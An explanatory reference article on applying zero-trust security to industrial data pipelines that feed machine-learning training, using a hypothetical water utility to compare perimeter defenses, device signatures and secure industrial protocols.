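# Zero-trust architecture for data pipelines that feed machine learning, from industrial equipment to training

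## How plant data becomes training data, and what zero trust means

Zero-trust architecture is an approach to computer security that does not trust a device, person or program just because of the network it is on. Every request for data or a service must pass a check of identity, context and risk. Security engineers developed the approach mainly for offices, cloud services and remote staff. Industrial operators now face a similar problem because they train machine-learning models on data from pumps, turbines and production lines, and much of this equipment accepts whatever arrives over its network as genuine. A model trained on this data can learn any errors, accidental or deliberate, introduced between the equipment and the training set.

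### The equipment and its networks

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls a physical process. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it broadly enough to include building ventilation and door locks as well as power stations and factories.

The basic unit is a control loop. In a water pumping station, a sensor measures the pressure in the outlet pipe and sends the value to a controller, a small rugged computer. The controller compares the value with a set point, the pressure that the operators want, and sends a correction to an actuator, here the drive that sets the speed of the pump's motor. The sensor then measures the result and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

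A utility with many stations cannot keep an operator at each one, so it runs supervisory software, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A server in a control center polls the controllers in the field, displays their values, raises alarms and sends out new set points. The historian, a plant database on the same local network, stores readings over time and supplies most industrial training data. NIST's *data historian* glossary entry describes a central database for statistical process control, which uses charts to detect when a process strays outside its normal variation. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, gives a definition in *OT Process Data Historian* that lists telemetry, events, alerts and alarms, which is closer to what a machine-learning team finds in a historian.

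The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2017) calculated that 100 wireless transmitters reporting every six seconds could send a historian tens of thousands of data points an hour. Its article also describes a change that matters for security. Historians once depended on a proprietary database on a local computer, but common interfaces now let many more outside systems read from and write to them.

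Engineers usually draw a plant's networks as a stack of levels, following the Purdue model. Sensors and actuators sit at Level 0, controllers at Level 1, supervisory software and operator screens at Level 2, and site-wide systems, often including the historian, at Level 3. Levels 4 and 5 hold the business networks. Many plants put a buffer network, called a demilitarized zone (DMZ), between Levels 3 and 4, so that the two sides exchange data through machines there instead of connecting directly. NIST advises firewall rules that allow traffic only between neighboring levels, which stops a Level 4 device from communicating directly with Levels 0, 1 or 2. A training job in the cloud is even further from the equipment, so it cannot query a sensor and has to work from data that has been copied more than once.

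### Why the equipment is so hard to secure

An office security team typically ranks confidentiality first, then integrity (whether data is correct and unaltered), then availability. For OT, NIST's guide gives the order as safety, availability, integrity, confidentiality, although its summary puts integrity ahead of availability. The priorities differ because OT controls physical equipment. Restarting a pump controller at noon may leave a district without water pressure, while restarting a payroll server might only inconvenience a few people. Operators often plan outages days or weeks ahead, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

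Under this ordering, a failed security check can only exclude a reading from the training set, because the pump has to keep running and the operator still has to see the value. The ordering also leaves a gap, because operators mostly need the current pressure reading to be correct, while a wrong value that does no harm in the control room stays in the training data for as long as the utility keeps that data.

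OT equipment is also older. NIST estimates that typical office components last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, with some OT systems passing 20. Owners have paid for operational, reliability and safety testing of that exact equipment, and replacing it or even updating its software can require new tests, a scheduled outage and a visit from the only vendor that supports it. Many of these systems run operating systems that no longer receive patches, and some controllers lack the memory or processing power for encryption. The devices at the start of the pipeline are therefore the least able to prove anything about the data they send. According to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies, most OT networks operate with neither authentication nor encryption.

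### An invented utility and its seven steps

A hypothetical water utility shows how much data is involved. It has 20 pumping stations, each with 100 sensors for pressure, flow, vibration, motor temperature and so on. Each sensor produces one reading a second, where a reading is one value from one sensor at one time. The utility therefore produces 2,000 readings a second, 172.8 million a day and about 1.2 billion a week. This is more frequent than in NIST's example of a SCADA system, which polls its field devices every 5 or 60 seconds. At those intervals, the same sensors would produce about 34.6 million or 2.9 million readings a day.

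The utility uses the readings to train a model that estimates which pumps are likely to fail. The data takes seven steps to get there:

1. The controller at each station collects the readings from the sensors.
2. The station gateway, a computer between the older controller and the wider network, translates the readings and forwards them.
3. The historian stores them.
4. A server in the buffer network receives a copy from the historian.
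5. Cloud storage receives the data from the buffer network.
6. A feature-building job reads the stored data and computes the inputs that the model uses, such as the average vibration of a pump over each hour.
7. Once a week, a retraining job fits the pump-failure model again on those features.

In an ordinary installation, the receiver at each handover accepts data because of where it came from. The historian accepts values from the gateway's network address, and the feature-building job reads whatever files are in the right folder. Attackers can exploit this, and accidental errors also get through, such as when a gateway converts to the wrong unit after a repair or a copying script writes the same day twice. The feature-building job makes such errors hard to trace. If it averages every sensor by the hour, it combines 3,600 readings into each average, reducing the week's 1.2 billion readings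 to 336,000 averages. Nobody can identify a wrong reading from those averages.

### What zero trust asks for

The standard reference on zero trust is NIST Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate access decisions for each request, granting only the privileges needed, and assuming that an attacker is already on the network. The aim is to reduce uncertainty in these decisions, which no design eliminates. A zero trust architecture is an organization's security plan built on these ideas. John Kindervag coined the name at the research firm Forrester, though the idea is older.

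*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207) sets out seven tenets. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect, so the historian, the buffer copy and the cloud storage are guarded separately even if they share a network. All communication needs the same protection, and a request from inside the control center must meet the same standard as one from an outside network. Access lasts for one session and covers the least that the task requires, and approval for one resource does not carry over to another. Access decisions follow a dynamic policy that can take into account the requester's identity, the software on its machine, the time, its past behavior and any attacks in progress. The organization monitors the security of all the devices it owns and may refuse access to one with a known weakness. Before granting access, the system authenticates the requester (confirming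 that it is the retraining job) and authorizes the request (checking that the job may read this data), and it can repeat both checks while access continues. The organization also gathers as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal that an organization may not fully reach. For example, they allow the evaluation behind a session to have taken place "sometime recently" rather than at the moment of the request. The tenets are harder to meet in some parts of the pump pipeline than in others. The utility can inspect a cloud server's software in minutes, but it may get almost no information from a 20-year-old controller that keeps no useful log.

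In a zero-trust architecture, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision by opening, monitoring and closing the connection. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which turns it into commands. These components exchange messages on a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries the data itself.

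Suppose the weekly retraining job starts at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and requests the past week's features from cloud storage. (The publication's "subjects", the parties that request access, include programs as well as people.) The request reaches the enforcement point in front of the storage, which is the only way in. The enforcement point forwards it to the policy administrator, and the administrator passes it to the policy engine. The engine then weighs several kinds of information:

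- the request itself, here read access to one week of features;
- the identity of the job, which it proves with a workload identity, a short-lived credential that belongs to a program and not to a person;
- the state of the machine, such as whether it runs the approved software with current patches;
- the conditions that the owners of the data have set for anyone who reads it;
- reports of current attacks.

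If the request is approved, the administrator generates a credential for this session and configures the enforcement point to open a read-only path to that week of features. The path closes when the job finishes or a time limit expires. If the job tried to overwrite the features or read the raw readings used to compute them, that would be a new request, which the policy could deny.

Rose and colleagues leave open how the engine should combine its inputs. A criteria-based engine requires every condition to hold. A score-based engine weights each input, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They consider scores more flexible, but criteria look like the better choice for the retraining job. A score lets one strong input make up for a weak one, so a job with a perfect credential and unapproved software might still get through. The usual argument for tolerance is that wrong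 refusals stop people from working. Here, a wrong refusal only leaves the utility with a model that is a few hours older, though the tradeoff would be very different for an operator's screen.

The engine can also judge each request alone or take the requester's history into account. In the publication's example, a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly requests more than 100. An engine without the history may miss this, since each request falls within the clerk's role. The weekly retraining job is far more regular than a clerk's work, and if its credential were used on a Wednesday to request a much larger table than usual, an engine that kept the history could flag the request even though the credential was valid.

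### Checks that travel with the data

These checks concern only access. The engine established that the job was genuine and had permission to read the features, but it could not verify that the features came from the pumps. Rose and colleagues point out that an enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its own place in the flow of traffic. The area behind it is an implicit trust zone, where everything is trusted equally. They compare this zone to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted. In the same way, once a file of altered vibration readings from one station is in the utility's cloud storage, it is trusted as much as the genuine files from the other 19.

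Data-centric zero trust applies checks and protections to the data itself, as well as to users and networks. Rose and colleagues describe a similar idea, asking that workflows keep a consistent security policy as they move between an organization's own infrastructure and someone else's. In the data-centric version, the checks also follow the data after it leaves the plant. Each batch of readings carries evidence of its origin and integrity, and possibly rules on its use, and each later step verifies the evidence before using the batch.

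For the utility, the gateway would attach the evidence at step 2, and the feature-building job would verify it at step 6, whatever had happened to the files in between. Before step 7, the features would have to pass an admission check, which determines whether a training job may use a dataset. If the utility changes cloud providers, its engineers have to rebuild the network controls, but they can still verify the evidence on three years of old readings.

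The feature-building job computes new values, such as hourly averages, that no gateway has approved, so the original evidence cannot cover them. The job has to attach its own evidence and record which verified inputs it used, and the utility then depends on nobody having tampered with the job. Data-centric checks therefore supplement access control but cannot replace it.

The evidence relies on three standard cryptographic tools. The simplest is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit of one reading gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share a SHA-256 hash. If the historian's server hashes Tuesday's readings before they leave, the feature-building job can hash the cloud copy and compare the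 two; a match means the copy is identical. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can replace the file can also replace a hash stored beside it. The comparison is therefore useful only if the original hash arrives by a route the attacker does not control.

A message authentication code uses a secret key shared by the sender and the receiver. The sender runs the data and the key through a function and attaches the resulting code, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce a valid code for altered data. This would work well between a station gateway and the historian, but it works badly over seven steps because the key that checks a code can also make one. If the historian, the buffer server and both cloud jobs held the gateway's key to check its readings, an intruder in any of the four could forge them.

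A digital signature uses two keys: the gateway keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and the utility distributes the matching public key, which can only check them. To sign a batch, the gateway hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. A program with the public key can then test whether the signature matches the data it received. A valid signature shows which key holder approved the data and that the data has not changed since. Signatures suit data that other systems must check, because those systems can verify a signature without being able to forge one. They also suit the priorities of OT, because signed readings can stay unencrypted. CISA notes that an expired certificate (the document that ties a public key to its owner) will not halt operations if the traffic remains readable.

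Any change to signed data invalidates the signature, even a data historian's harmless rounding of the last decimal place. An old signed batch remains valid, so the signed data has to include a timestamp or sequence number, or an attacker could resend last month's readings as this month's. The gateway also signs whatever it receives, so readings from a stuck sensor still get valid signatures.

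## How zero trust differs from perimeter security on the same pipeline

Perimeter security guards the edge of a network and largely trusts what is inside it, but few plants rely on a single edge. Operators usually put firewalls between the levels of the Purdue model. Many also separate sites from one another and keep safety systems, which shut equipment down before it becomes dangerous, on their own network. Engineers call this segmentation, and much of its vocabulary comes from ISA/IEC 62443, a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. A zone is a group of devices with the same security needs, and a conduit is the set of channels that carries traffic between zones. At the water utility, the control center, the buffer network and each pumping station could be separate zones. The conduit from each station would carry readings out and set points in, and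 the firewalls would block everything else.

### What zones do well

OT engineers were dividing networks long before anyone used the term zero trust. According to CISA, segmentation has been a core principle of OT design for decades and is often the primary line of defense, whereas office networks historically relied on one strong edge. Plants divided their networks to stop a fault in one part of the process from spreading to another, but segmentation also limits an attacker. Someone who breaks into station 7 has access to only one station out of 20 and has to get through a firewall to reach anything else.

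CISA also advises owners to design each zone to keep running without outside networks. A firewall rule stored at the station still works when the link to the control center fails, but a zero-trust check may fail because the enforcement point has to reach a policy decision point that may be elsewhere. At a December 2026 event covered in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells identity software, said that ordinary single sign-on has limits at disconnected sites and recommended registering contractors locally in advance.

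Recent attacks suggest that many water utilities would gain a lot from ordinary perimeter measures. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with non-OT systems. A well-run perimeter would probably have kept most of these attackers out, so a utility in this condition should fix its perimeter before buying a policy engine.

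Attackers can also get past zone boundaries. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, asked industrial operators in 2026 how attackers first get in. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 44% named devices reachable from the internet, up from 33% a year earlier, and 24% named removable media, up from 15%. The second figure matters more for a well-segmented plant, because a technician with a USB drive or an engineering laptop carries files past every firewall. The figures are self-reported, and some of the rise may come from better detection or a different mix of respondents.

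### How the alternative arose

The case against perimeter security began with office networks. In 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs, mostly from large European companies, formed the Jericho Forum. They argued that the network perimeter was already disappearing, because firewalls let through partners, remote staff and web traffic. They called this de-perimeterisation and wanted protection to move closer to the computers and the data. One of the forum's design principles was that the data's own security attributes should control access to it, which is close to what this reference calls data-centric zero trust.

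In 2010, John Kindervag of Forrester compared the typical network to a candy with a hard shell and a soft center. He proposed that companies treat internal traffic with the same suspicion as outside traffic, grant only the access each task needs, and inspect and log everything.

Google built the first well-known large implementation of zero trust. In January 2010 it disclosed that attackers had broken into its corporate network the previous year and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, which security researchers named Operation Aurora, also hit many other companies. Google responded with BeyondCorp, which removed the privileges of being on the corporate network. It kept an inventory of company laptops, gave each a certificate, and put internal applications behind a proxy that checked both the person and the laptop. Staff could then work from a café under the same access rules as in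 the office.

BeyondCorp suited Google because most of its staff used managed laptops to reach web applications. A 20-year-old pump controller has no certificate and cannot install one, and the weekly retraining job has no user to answer a login prompt. A comparison with perimeter security therefore has to go through the actual pipeline step by step.

### Five events at the water utility

Suppose the utility builds the same seven-step pipeline twice. The perimeter version has firewalls between zones, a buffer network, and a cloud account that outsiders cannot enter. Machines inside a zone accept each other's traffic, and jobs inside the cloud account can read and write all of its storage. The zero-trust version keeps the firewalls and adds a policy decision on each session, a signature from the station gateway on each batch of readings, and an admission check before training.

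| Event | What the perimeter stops | What zero trust also stops | What neither stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen contractor password | Direct connections from the internet to pumps | Logins without a second factor or outside agreed hours | Misuse of a contractor's approved session |
| Compromised gateway | Most movement from that station to other zones | Readings sent under another station's name | False readings signed with the gateway's own key |
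| Altered historian table | Changes from outside the control center's network | Most unauthorized edits, and the use of altered signed readings in training | Changes to readings that predate signing |
| Over-privileged cloud training job | Commands from the cloud to pumps, if no inbound path exists | Access beyond one week of features, if the policy is that narrow | Damage within the job's proper permissions |
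| Sensor reporting false values | Tampering with the sensor from other zones | Replacement of its readings after the gateway | Wrong readings from a genuine sensor |

A contractor who maintains the motor drives connects from home through an encrypted tunnel into the control center's network. If an attacker buys the contractor's password under perimeter security, the firewalls still block every other connection from the internet, but the tunnel accepts the password, and the attacker can then try to access every system on that network, including the historian. Under zero trust, the contractor has to go through a jump host, a hardened machine in the buffer network that is the only entry point for remote sessions. The jump host requires a second factor, such as a hardware token, and the policy engine approves access to one drive during an agreed window. If that window opens for two hours a month,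 an attacker who had also stolen the token could use it for only 24 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

At the December event that MeriTalk covered, Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, an access-control vendor, urged agencies to go further and assume that contractors' devices are already compromised. An intermediary would carry each session, record it, insert the equipment's password without showing it to the contractor, and let staff end it at once. An attacker in control of the laptop could still wait for an approved session and change whatever the contractor is allowed to change. CISA treats emergency access to OT as non-negotiable, since a locked-out operator may be unable to prevent an accident, so every plant will have some accounts that skip part of the checks. An attacker could use these accounts too, and the agencies' answer is to limit how long they last and audit them closely.

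The gateway at station 7 is a harder case because the utility opened its connection to the historian on purpose. If an attacker takes over the gateway, the firewalls should block access to most other zones, but they will pass the false readings. An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, makes the same point about engineering workstations. They have to be able to reprogram controllers, so they give an attacker a route that the plant built for maintenance. The article calls for testing designs against the compromise of an authorized path and the failure of a gateway.

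Zero trust mainly limits how much the attacker can falsify. Station 7 supplies 5% of the utility's readings. In the perimeter version, the attacker could also send values labeled as coming from other stations, unless someone has tied each sensor's name to one gateway. In the zero-trust version, the gateway's key is valid only for its own 100 sensors, and a machine that imitates the gateway's network address is rejected because it lacks the key. But false readings from station 7 carry valid signatures, and the access policy accepts them as it does real ones. Once engineers discover the break-in, they can use the signatures to find all the batches from that gateway since the suspected date, about 60 million readings a week, and retrain without them.

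An intruder on a control-center server might instead open the historian and smooth out last spring's vibration readings from pumps that later failed. This is data poisoning, the deliberate alteration or insertion of training data to change what a model learns. A model trained on the altered readings would give vibration less weight, because the data would no longer show vibration rising before the pumps failed. Perimeter security helps only if the intruder starts outside the control center's network. A zero-trust policy can let gateways add readings but require a separate, logged approval for anyone to edit old ones. If an edit happens anyway, the altered readings no longer match the gateway's signature, so the feature-building job can reject them. This check works only if the utility keeps the signed batches as well as the historian's own table. It also can't protect readings stored before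 the gateways began signing, which may be most of the history a pump-failure model needs, since pumps fail rarely. The signatures also don't cover the records of which pumps failed, which maintenance staff type in.

The plant's firewalls offer little protection against the fourth event because the retraining job runs in the cloud. They can still stop a compromised job from sending commands to the pumps, particularly if the link out of the plant is a data diode, hardware that passes data in only one direction. Many operators have given up that protection. Help Net Security reports that among plants in the SANS survey with AI in operation, 26% of the deployments can write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through the cloud, and operators of another 26% were unsure whether theirs could.

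In the perimeter version's cloud account, a faulty software library in the retraining job could overwrite three years of raw readings, about 189 billion of them. The zero-trust version prevents this because the job has only read access to one week of features. This protection depends on a narrow policy, because if the policy allows the job to do everything, the engine will approve every request the job makes. Engineers in a hurry do write such broad policies. Even under a narrow policy, the job can produce a bad model from the features it may read.

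Neither design detects a sensor that reports false values. If a vibration sensor works loose and reads low, the firewalls are irrelevant, the gateway signs the low values, and every later check passes. The access controls still help narrow down the cause, because matching signatures mean the error arose at or before the gateway. One sensor contributes 168 of the week's 336,000 averages, so the effect may be small unless that sensor is on a pump that is about to fail. Finding the error requires comparing the readings with those of other sensors and with the physics of the pump.

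Of the five events, zero trust makes the largest difference to the stolen password, the altered table and the over-privileged job, where someone uses access they should not have. It makes much less difference when a legitimate source produces wrong data.

### Why copied data strains a perimeter

Zones worked well for control traffic because when the control center sends a new set point to a pump, the controller uses it within seconds, inside the network that protected it. But a reading collected for training is copied to the historian, the buffer server and the cloud, which have different administrators and rules. The cloud copy may sit for years before a job uses it.

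An alteration at any of the three places can end up in the model. Suppose each place has a 1% chance per year of an unnoticed alteration, independent of the others. The chance of at least one unnoticed alteration in a year is then 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Even if a stronger firewall eliminated the historian's risk, the total would only fall to about 2%, because the other two places would be as exposed as before. Each new user, such as a consultant or a second cloud service, adds another place where the data could be altered.

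Under perimeter security, a file's protection depends on where it is at a given time, and a later copy carries no record of how earlier copies were protected. Suppose an analyst downloads station 3's readings to a laptop in March to correct the timestamps, then uploads the corrected file to the same cloud folder. Its columns and name look like those of the other files. Eight months later, an engineer looking at the folder can't tell that it spent a week on a laptop outside every zone. The access logs might show this, if the utility has kept them and somebody checks.

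The repaired file would fail a check of the gateway's signature, even though the analyst meant well. The utility would need a way to approve legitimate repairs and record who made them and why. This is extra work that nobody had to do under the perimeter design, because the change went unnoticed.

### The official positions in 2026

In the April 2026 guide, CISA and its four partner US agencies advise operators to keep their networks segmented into zones and to treat segmentation as a policy they keep enforcing and checking. Many plants treat it as a design decision made once. The agencies call a blanket application of IT-focused zero trust to OT "neither reasonable nor feasible", but they also consider traditional perimeter defenses no longer sufficient. They warn against buying equipment on the assumption that an air gap (a complete physical separation from other networks) will protect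 it. Where a device cannot support a check itself, they recommend a compensating control, a protection placed around the device, such as tighter network rules or separate monitoring.

CISA advises against connecting office and plant identity systems directly, although companies that adopt zero trust often bring all their accounts into one identity system so that one engine can evaluate every request. It advises this because attackers who steal credentials from an office network can use them to move into a plant that shares those accounts. Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored attackers, has stolen credentials from office networks. The pump pipeline crosses the boundary between plant and office, so the utility would need one identity system for its gateways and historian, another for its cloud jobs, and an agreed way for the cloud jobs to check the gateways' signatures without shared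 accounts.

On October 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a guidance sheet, *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. According to MeriTalk, it is mainly for owners and operators of national security systems, Department of War networks and defense contractors' networks. The NSA also recommends it to people who protect other critical infrastructure, and names water among the sectors at risk. The announcement set no deadline. The sheet calls for continuous verification of workflows and communications as well as users and devices, which is the part most relevant to a data pipeline.

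Judging by the press accounts, most of what the sheet adds to the April guide is about AI. ExecutiveGov reports the agency's view that connecting AI to OT creates new ways to attack a plant, and that attackers already use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster. In December 2025, the NSA (2025), CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and others had already published principles for integrating AI into OT. Neither press account mentions the data used to train the models, so the sheet may be less useful to a utility worried about altered readings than to one worried about an AI system that sends commands to its pumps.

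Other US bodies have also decided that OT needs its own rules. The Department of War has published zero trust activities and outcomes specifically for OT. MeriTalk describes them as high-level requirements with the same two tiers, target and advanced, as the department's IT strategy. UA.News' *Pentagon sets 2030 target for weapons cyber protection*, summarizing a Defense News report, gives 2030 as the target for beginning to introduce zero trust tools in OT and weapons systems, while office networks have a mandatory 2027 deadline. NIST released a draft revision of its OT guide on September 21, 2026, with new architecture guidelines on applying zero trust principles, and took comments until November 30.

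In October the OT Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked CISA for binding rules for federal civilian agencies' OT. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*, the proposed baseline covers device inventory, segmentation, remote access, configuration management, incident preparation and tested recovery. Most of that is sound perimeter practice. Government auditors had just found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met an existing requirement to inventory their networked devices, and an agency cannot write a firewall rule or a zero-trust policy for a device it does not know it owns.

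### Whether good zoning is already zero trust

Some industrial engineers think much of this debate is about a new name for old work. Under ISA/IEC 62443, an owner divides the plant into zones by risk and gives each one a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). Beyond zoning, the standards include requirements for authenticating users, limiting what each may do, protecting the integrity of communications and responding to incidents. Above the lowest level, systems must authenticate software and devices as well as people. The ISA's August 2024 paper, *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards*, maps the existing standards to zero-trust objectives, according to Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT*. Nozomi sells OT monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in both zero trust and the standards.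 CISA also presents its April guide as consistent with the standards.

Much of the objection is right. The perimeter version in the table is a fairly ordinary installation, and a plant that applied ISA/IEC 62443 thoroughly would do better. It would probably require a second factor from the contractor and restrict who can edit the historian. An owner can also shrink zones until each contains a single machine, and CISA describes controls that go down to read and write permissions on individual data points in a controller. At that scale, zoning is hard to distinguish from zero trust.

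One difference between perimeter security and zero trust is when access is approved. In perimeter security, an engineer who sets up a conduit approves a type of traffic in advance, such as transfers from the historian to the buffer server. Every later transfer of that type then passes, whether it is the usual nightly copy or a request for ten years of data at noon on a holiday. Zero trust calls for a new decision on each session, so the policy engine could refuse the holiday request. The practical gain may be small for the historian's nightly copy, which hardly varies, and a strict limit on the conduit's volume would provide some of the same protection. The gain is larger for people and cloud jobs, whose requests vary more.

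The other difference is that a security level belongs to a zone. The utility could draw a zone around its cloud storage and set a target level for it, which would close part of the gap in the fourth event. But suppose someone exports a table from the historian, whose zone has a target of 3, to an analyst's storage account in a zone with a target of 1. The readings are identical in both places, so a retraining job that takes them from the analyst's account cannot determine which level of protection they had along the way.

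## Identifying devices and signing their readings

The retraining job could accept readings from the analyst's storage account if they still had the signature of the gateway that first received them. That signature is useful only if the utility has given each gateway an identity in advance and every receiver checks more than the signature.

### From a key to a verified reading

When a technician installs the gateway at station 7, it generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, ideally in a security chip that signs data without releasing the key. The utility's certificate authority, a service run by its security team, then issues a certificate. This short file lists the gateway's name and public key, the certificate's start and expiry dates, and perhaps the 100 sensors whose readings the gateway may send. The authority signs the file with its own private key.

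The first registration is the riskiest moment, because the authority must be sure that the public key came from the gateway at station 7 and not from someone's laptop. The technician can read a hash of the key off the gateway's screen and confirm it by phone. Some manufacturers also install an IEEE 802.1AR certificate at the factory, and the authority can compare the serial number in it with the purchase order.

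In normal operation, the gateway collects 6,000 readings, one minute's worth, adds the time and the next batch number, and signs the whole package. A receiver such as the feature-building job first checks the signature with the gateway's public key, which reveals any change made since signing.

That test proves little by itself, because anyone can create a key pair and sign false readings with it. The job therefore also checks the authority's signature on the certificate and the name inside it. An impostor would have no certificate, or one for a different device. The authority signs all 20 gateway certificates, so the job needs only the authority's public key, and the utility can add a station without changing the job.

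Next, the job checks that the certificate was valid when the gateway signed the batch. It compares the signing date with the certificate's dates and consults the revocation list, which names the certificates that the authority has withdrawn, including those of gateways that the utility has lost or retired. Web browsers check the expiry date against today's date, but the feature-building job may read a March 2026 batch in 2029, long after the certificate expired. The utility must therefore keep old certificates and revocation lists for as long as it keeps the readings.

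The last check is freshness, which catches old batches that an attacker resends. If the attacker recorded a week of normal readings at station 7 in March and resent them in June, when a pump bearing is wearing out, the signature and certificate would both pass. But the time stamps would be from March, and the receiver would already have batches with those numbers.

Batch numbers suit training data better than the strict time limit a control system might use, which refuses any message more than a few seconds old. If the radio link to a station fails for six hours, the gateway stores 360 batches and sends them when the link returns, and such a limit would discard them all. A repeated batch number indicates a replay or an accidental copy, as when the script wrote the same day twice. A gap in the numbers indicates that batches are late, lost or held back.

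### Why industrial protocols accept any sender

Most plant equipment can't prove its identity or sign its readings. Modbus is one of the oldest and most common industrial protocols. A Modbus request contains the receiving device's address, a code for the action (such as reading a block of values), a starting position and a count, but no field identifies the sender. The version for serial cables adds a checksum to detect errors from electrical noise, but anyone can compute a correct checksum for a false message. The station's controller responds to any device that sends a request, and the gateway accepts any response in the right format.

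Leaving out authentication made sense when Modicon introduced Modbus for its controllers in 1979. The protocol linked a few devices over a cable inside a locked building, the processors were weak, and staff wanted to swap a broken controller in minutes without setting up keys. The equipment stayed in use after it was connected to wider networks. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) lists Modbus, EtherNet/IP, Profinet and the basic version of DNP3 among the protocols without built-in authentication. An attacker on such a network can read the values, alter messages in transit, or record valid messages and replay them.

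### How the secure versions work

Modbus, EtherNet/IP and DNP3 now have secure versions. The Modbus Organization (2018) announced one that places the unchanged Modbus message inside Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. Both ends prove their identity with certificates, whereas on the web usually only the server does. The requesting device's certificate can also include a role, so a controller could let the historian read values but not change them. CIP Security does much the same for EtherNet/IP, which is common in factories. It uses TLS for ordinary messages and a variant, DTLS, for real-time data, where a lost packet must not hold up the next one.

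DNP3, which many water and electricity utilities use, has an extension called Secure Authentication that works by challenge and response. When a controller receives an important command, it replies with a random number. The sender combines that number, the command and a shared secret key into a message authentication code, and the controller carries out the command only if the code is correct. Because the random number changes each time, an attacker can't reuse a recorded exchange. The extension does not encrypt anything. It is designed mainly to protect commands, and authentication of ordinary readings is optional, so a utility could turn the extension on and still collect unauthenticated training data.

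OPC UA is a newer protocol that connects products from different vendors, and its designers included security from the start. It offers three security modes: none, signing, and signing with encryption. Programs identify themselves to each other with certificates and then agree on temporary shared keys for the messages that follow.

All of these protocols protect a connection between two machines. Once the connection is open, they rely on message authentication codes. Because both ends hold the keys, the historian can verify that a reading came from the gateway but cannot prove it to the feature-building job. The utility therefore needs the gateway's own signature on the training data, even where every connection uses a secure protocol.

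### Why operators leave them off

For *Missed Opportunities* (2022), researchers at RWTH Aachen University and the Fraunhofer institute FKIE scanned the whole IPv4 internet for ten industrial protocols and found TLS on only 6.5% of the hosts. The share was 7.2% for newer protocols and 0.4% for traditional ones, and 42% of the hosts with TLS had security faults such as missing access control. The figures are four years old and cover only equipment reachable from the internet, so results could differ for well-run plants, which keep their controllers off it.

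According to MeriTalk, CISA said in February 2026 that secure versions of industrial protocols had been available for more than two decades. That is too long for Modbus, because the Modbus Organization expected the first products using its secure version in 2019. Seven years is still enough time for much wider adoption.

Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarizes CISA's interviews with owners and operators in five sectors, including water, about why secure protocols for industrial equipment aren't more widely used. Operators reported that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes with license fees on top. Most found certificates difficult to deploy and maintain, and needed outside help. They also worried about delay, since IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, allows some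 protection messages only three milliseconds from end to end. Delay is a serious concern for a relay that has to disconnect a faulty power line, but it hardly matters for a pump sensor that reports once a second to a training archive.

Compatibility with older devices is another major reason security features go unused. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buying guide written with agencies from several countries, explains that manufacturers often ship new devices with these features disabled so that they can communicate with older ones. Operators may then leave the features off for the life of the product. If a network has 19 new controllers and one old one, the simplest setting that works for all 20 is to leave security off. The guide recommends products that use security by default and reduce it only for the devices that need it.

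The details of a standard can also discourage people from using it. In a forum thread, *MODBUS/TCP Security (over TLS)*, an engineer complains that secure Modbus puts the operator's role in each client certificate. According to the engineer, every connection needs its own certificate from an authority that the other end accepts, so a server that polls 20 stations would need 20 certificates, whereas one would be enough with OPC UA.

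### Wrapping an old protocol at the gateway

CISA's April 2026 guide recommends wrapping equipment that has no secure protocol, or has one the operator can't turn on. The old device keeps using its protocol over a short distance, and a gateway forwards the traffic through an encrypted and authenticated tunnel. At station 7, the gateway would poll the controller in plain Modbus, sign the readings and send them to the control center over TLS, so the utility wouldn't need to modify the controller. *Secure by Demand* describes a gradual version, in which an operator replaces devices as they fail and each new device includes a gateway for its older neighbors.

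Help Net Security notes that wrapping does not protect communications beyond the gateway's coverage. In the pump pipeline, this leaves the link from the sensor to the gateway unprotected. The signature on a vibration reading proves that the gateway at station 7 received the value, but not that the vibration sensor produced it.

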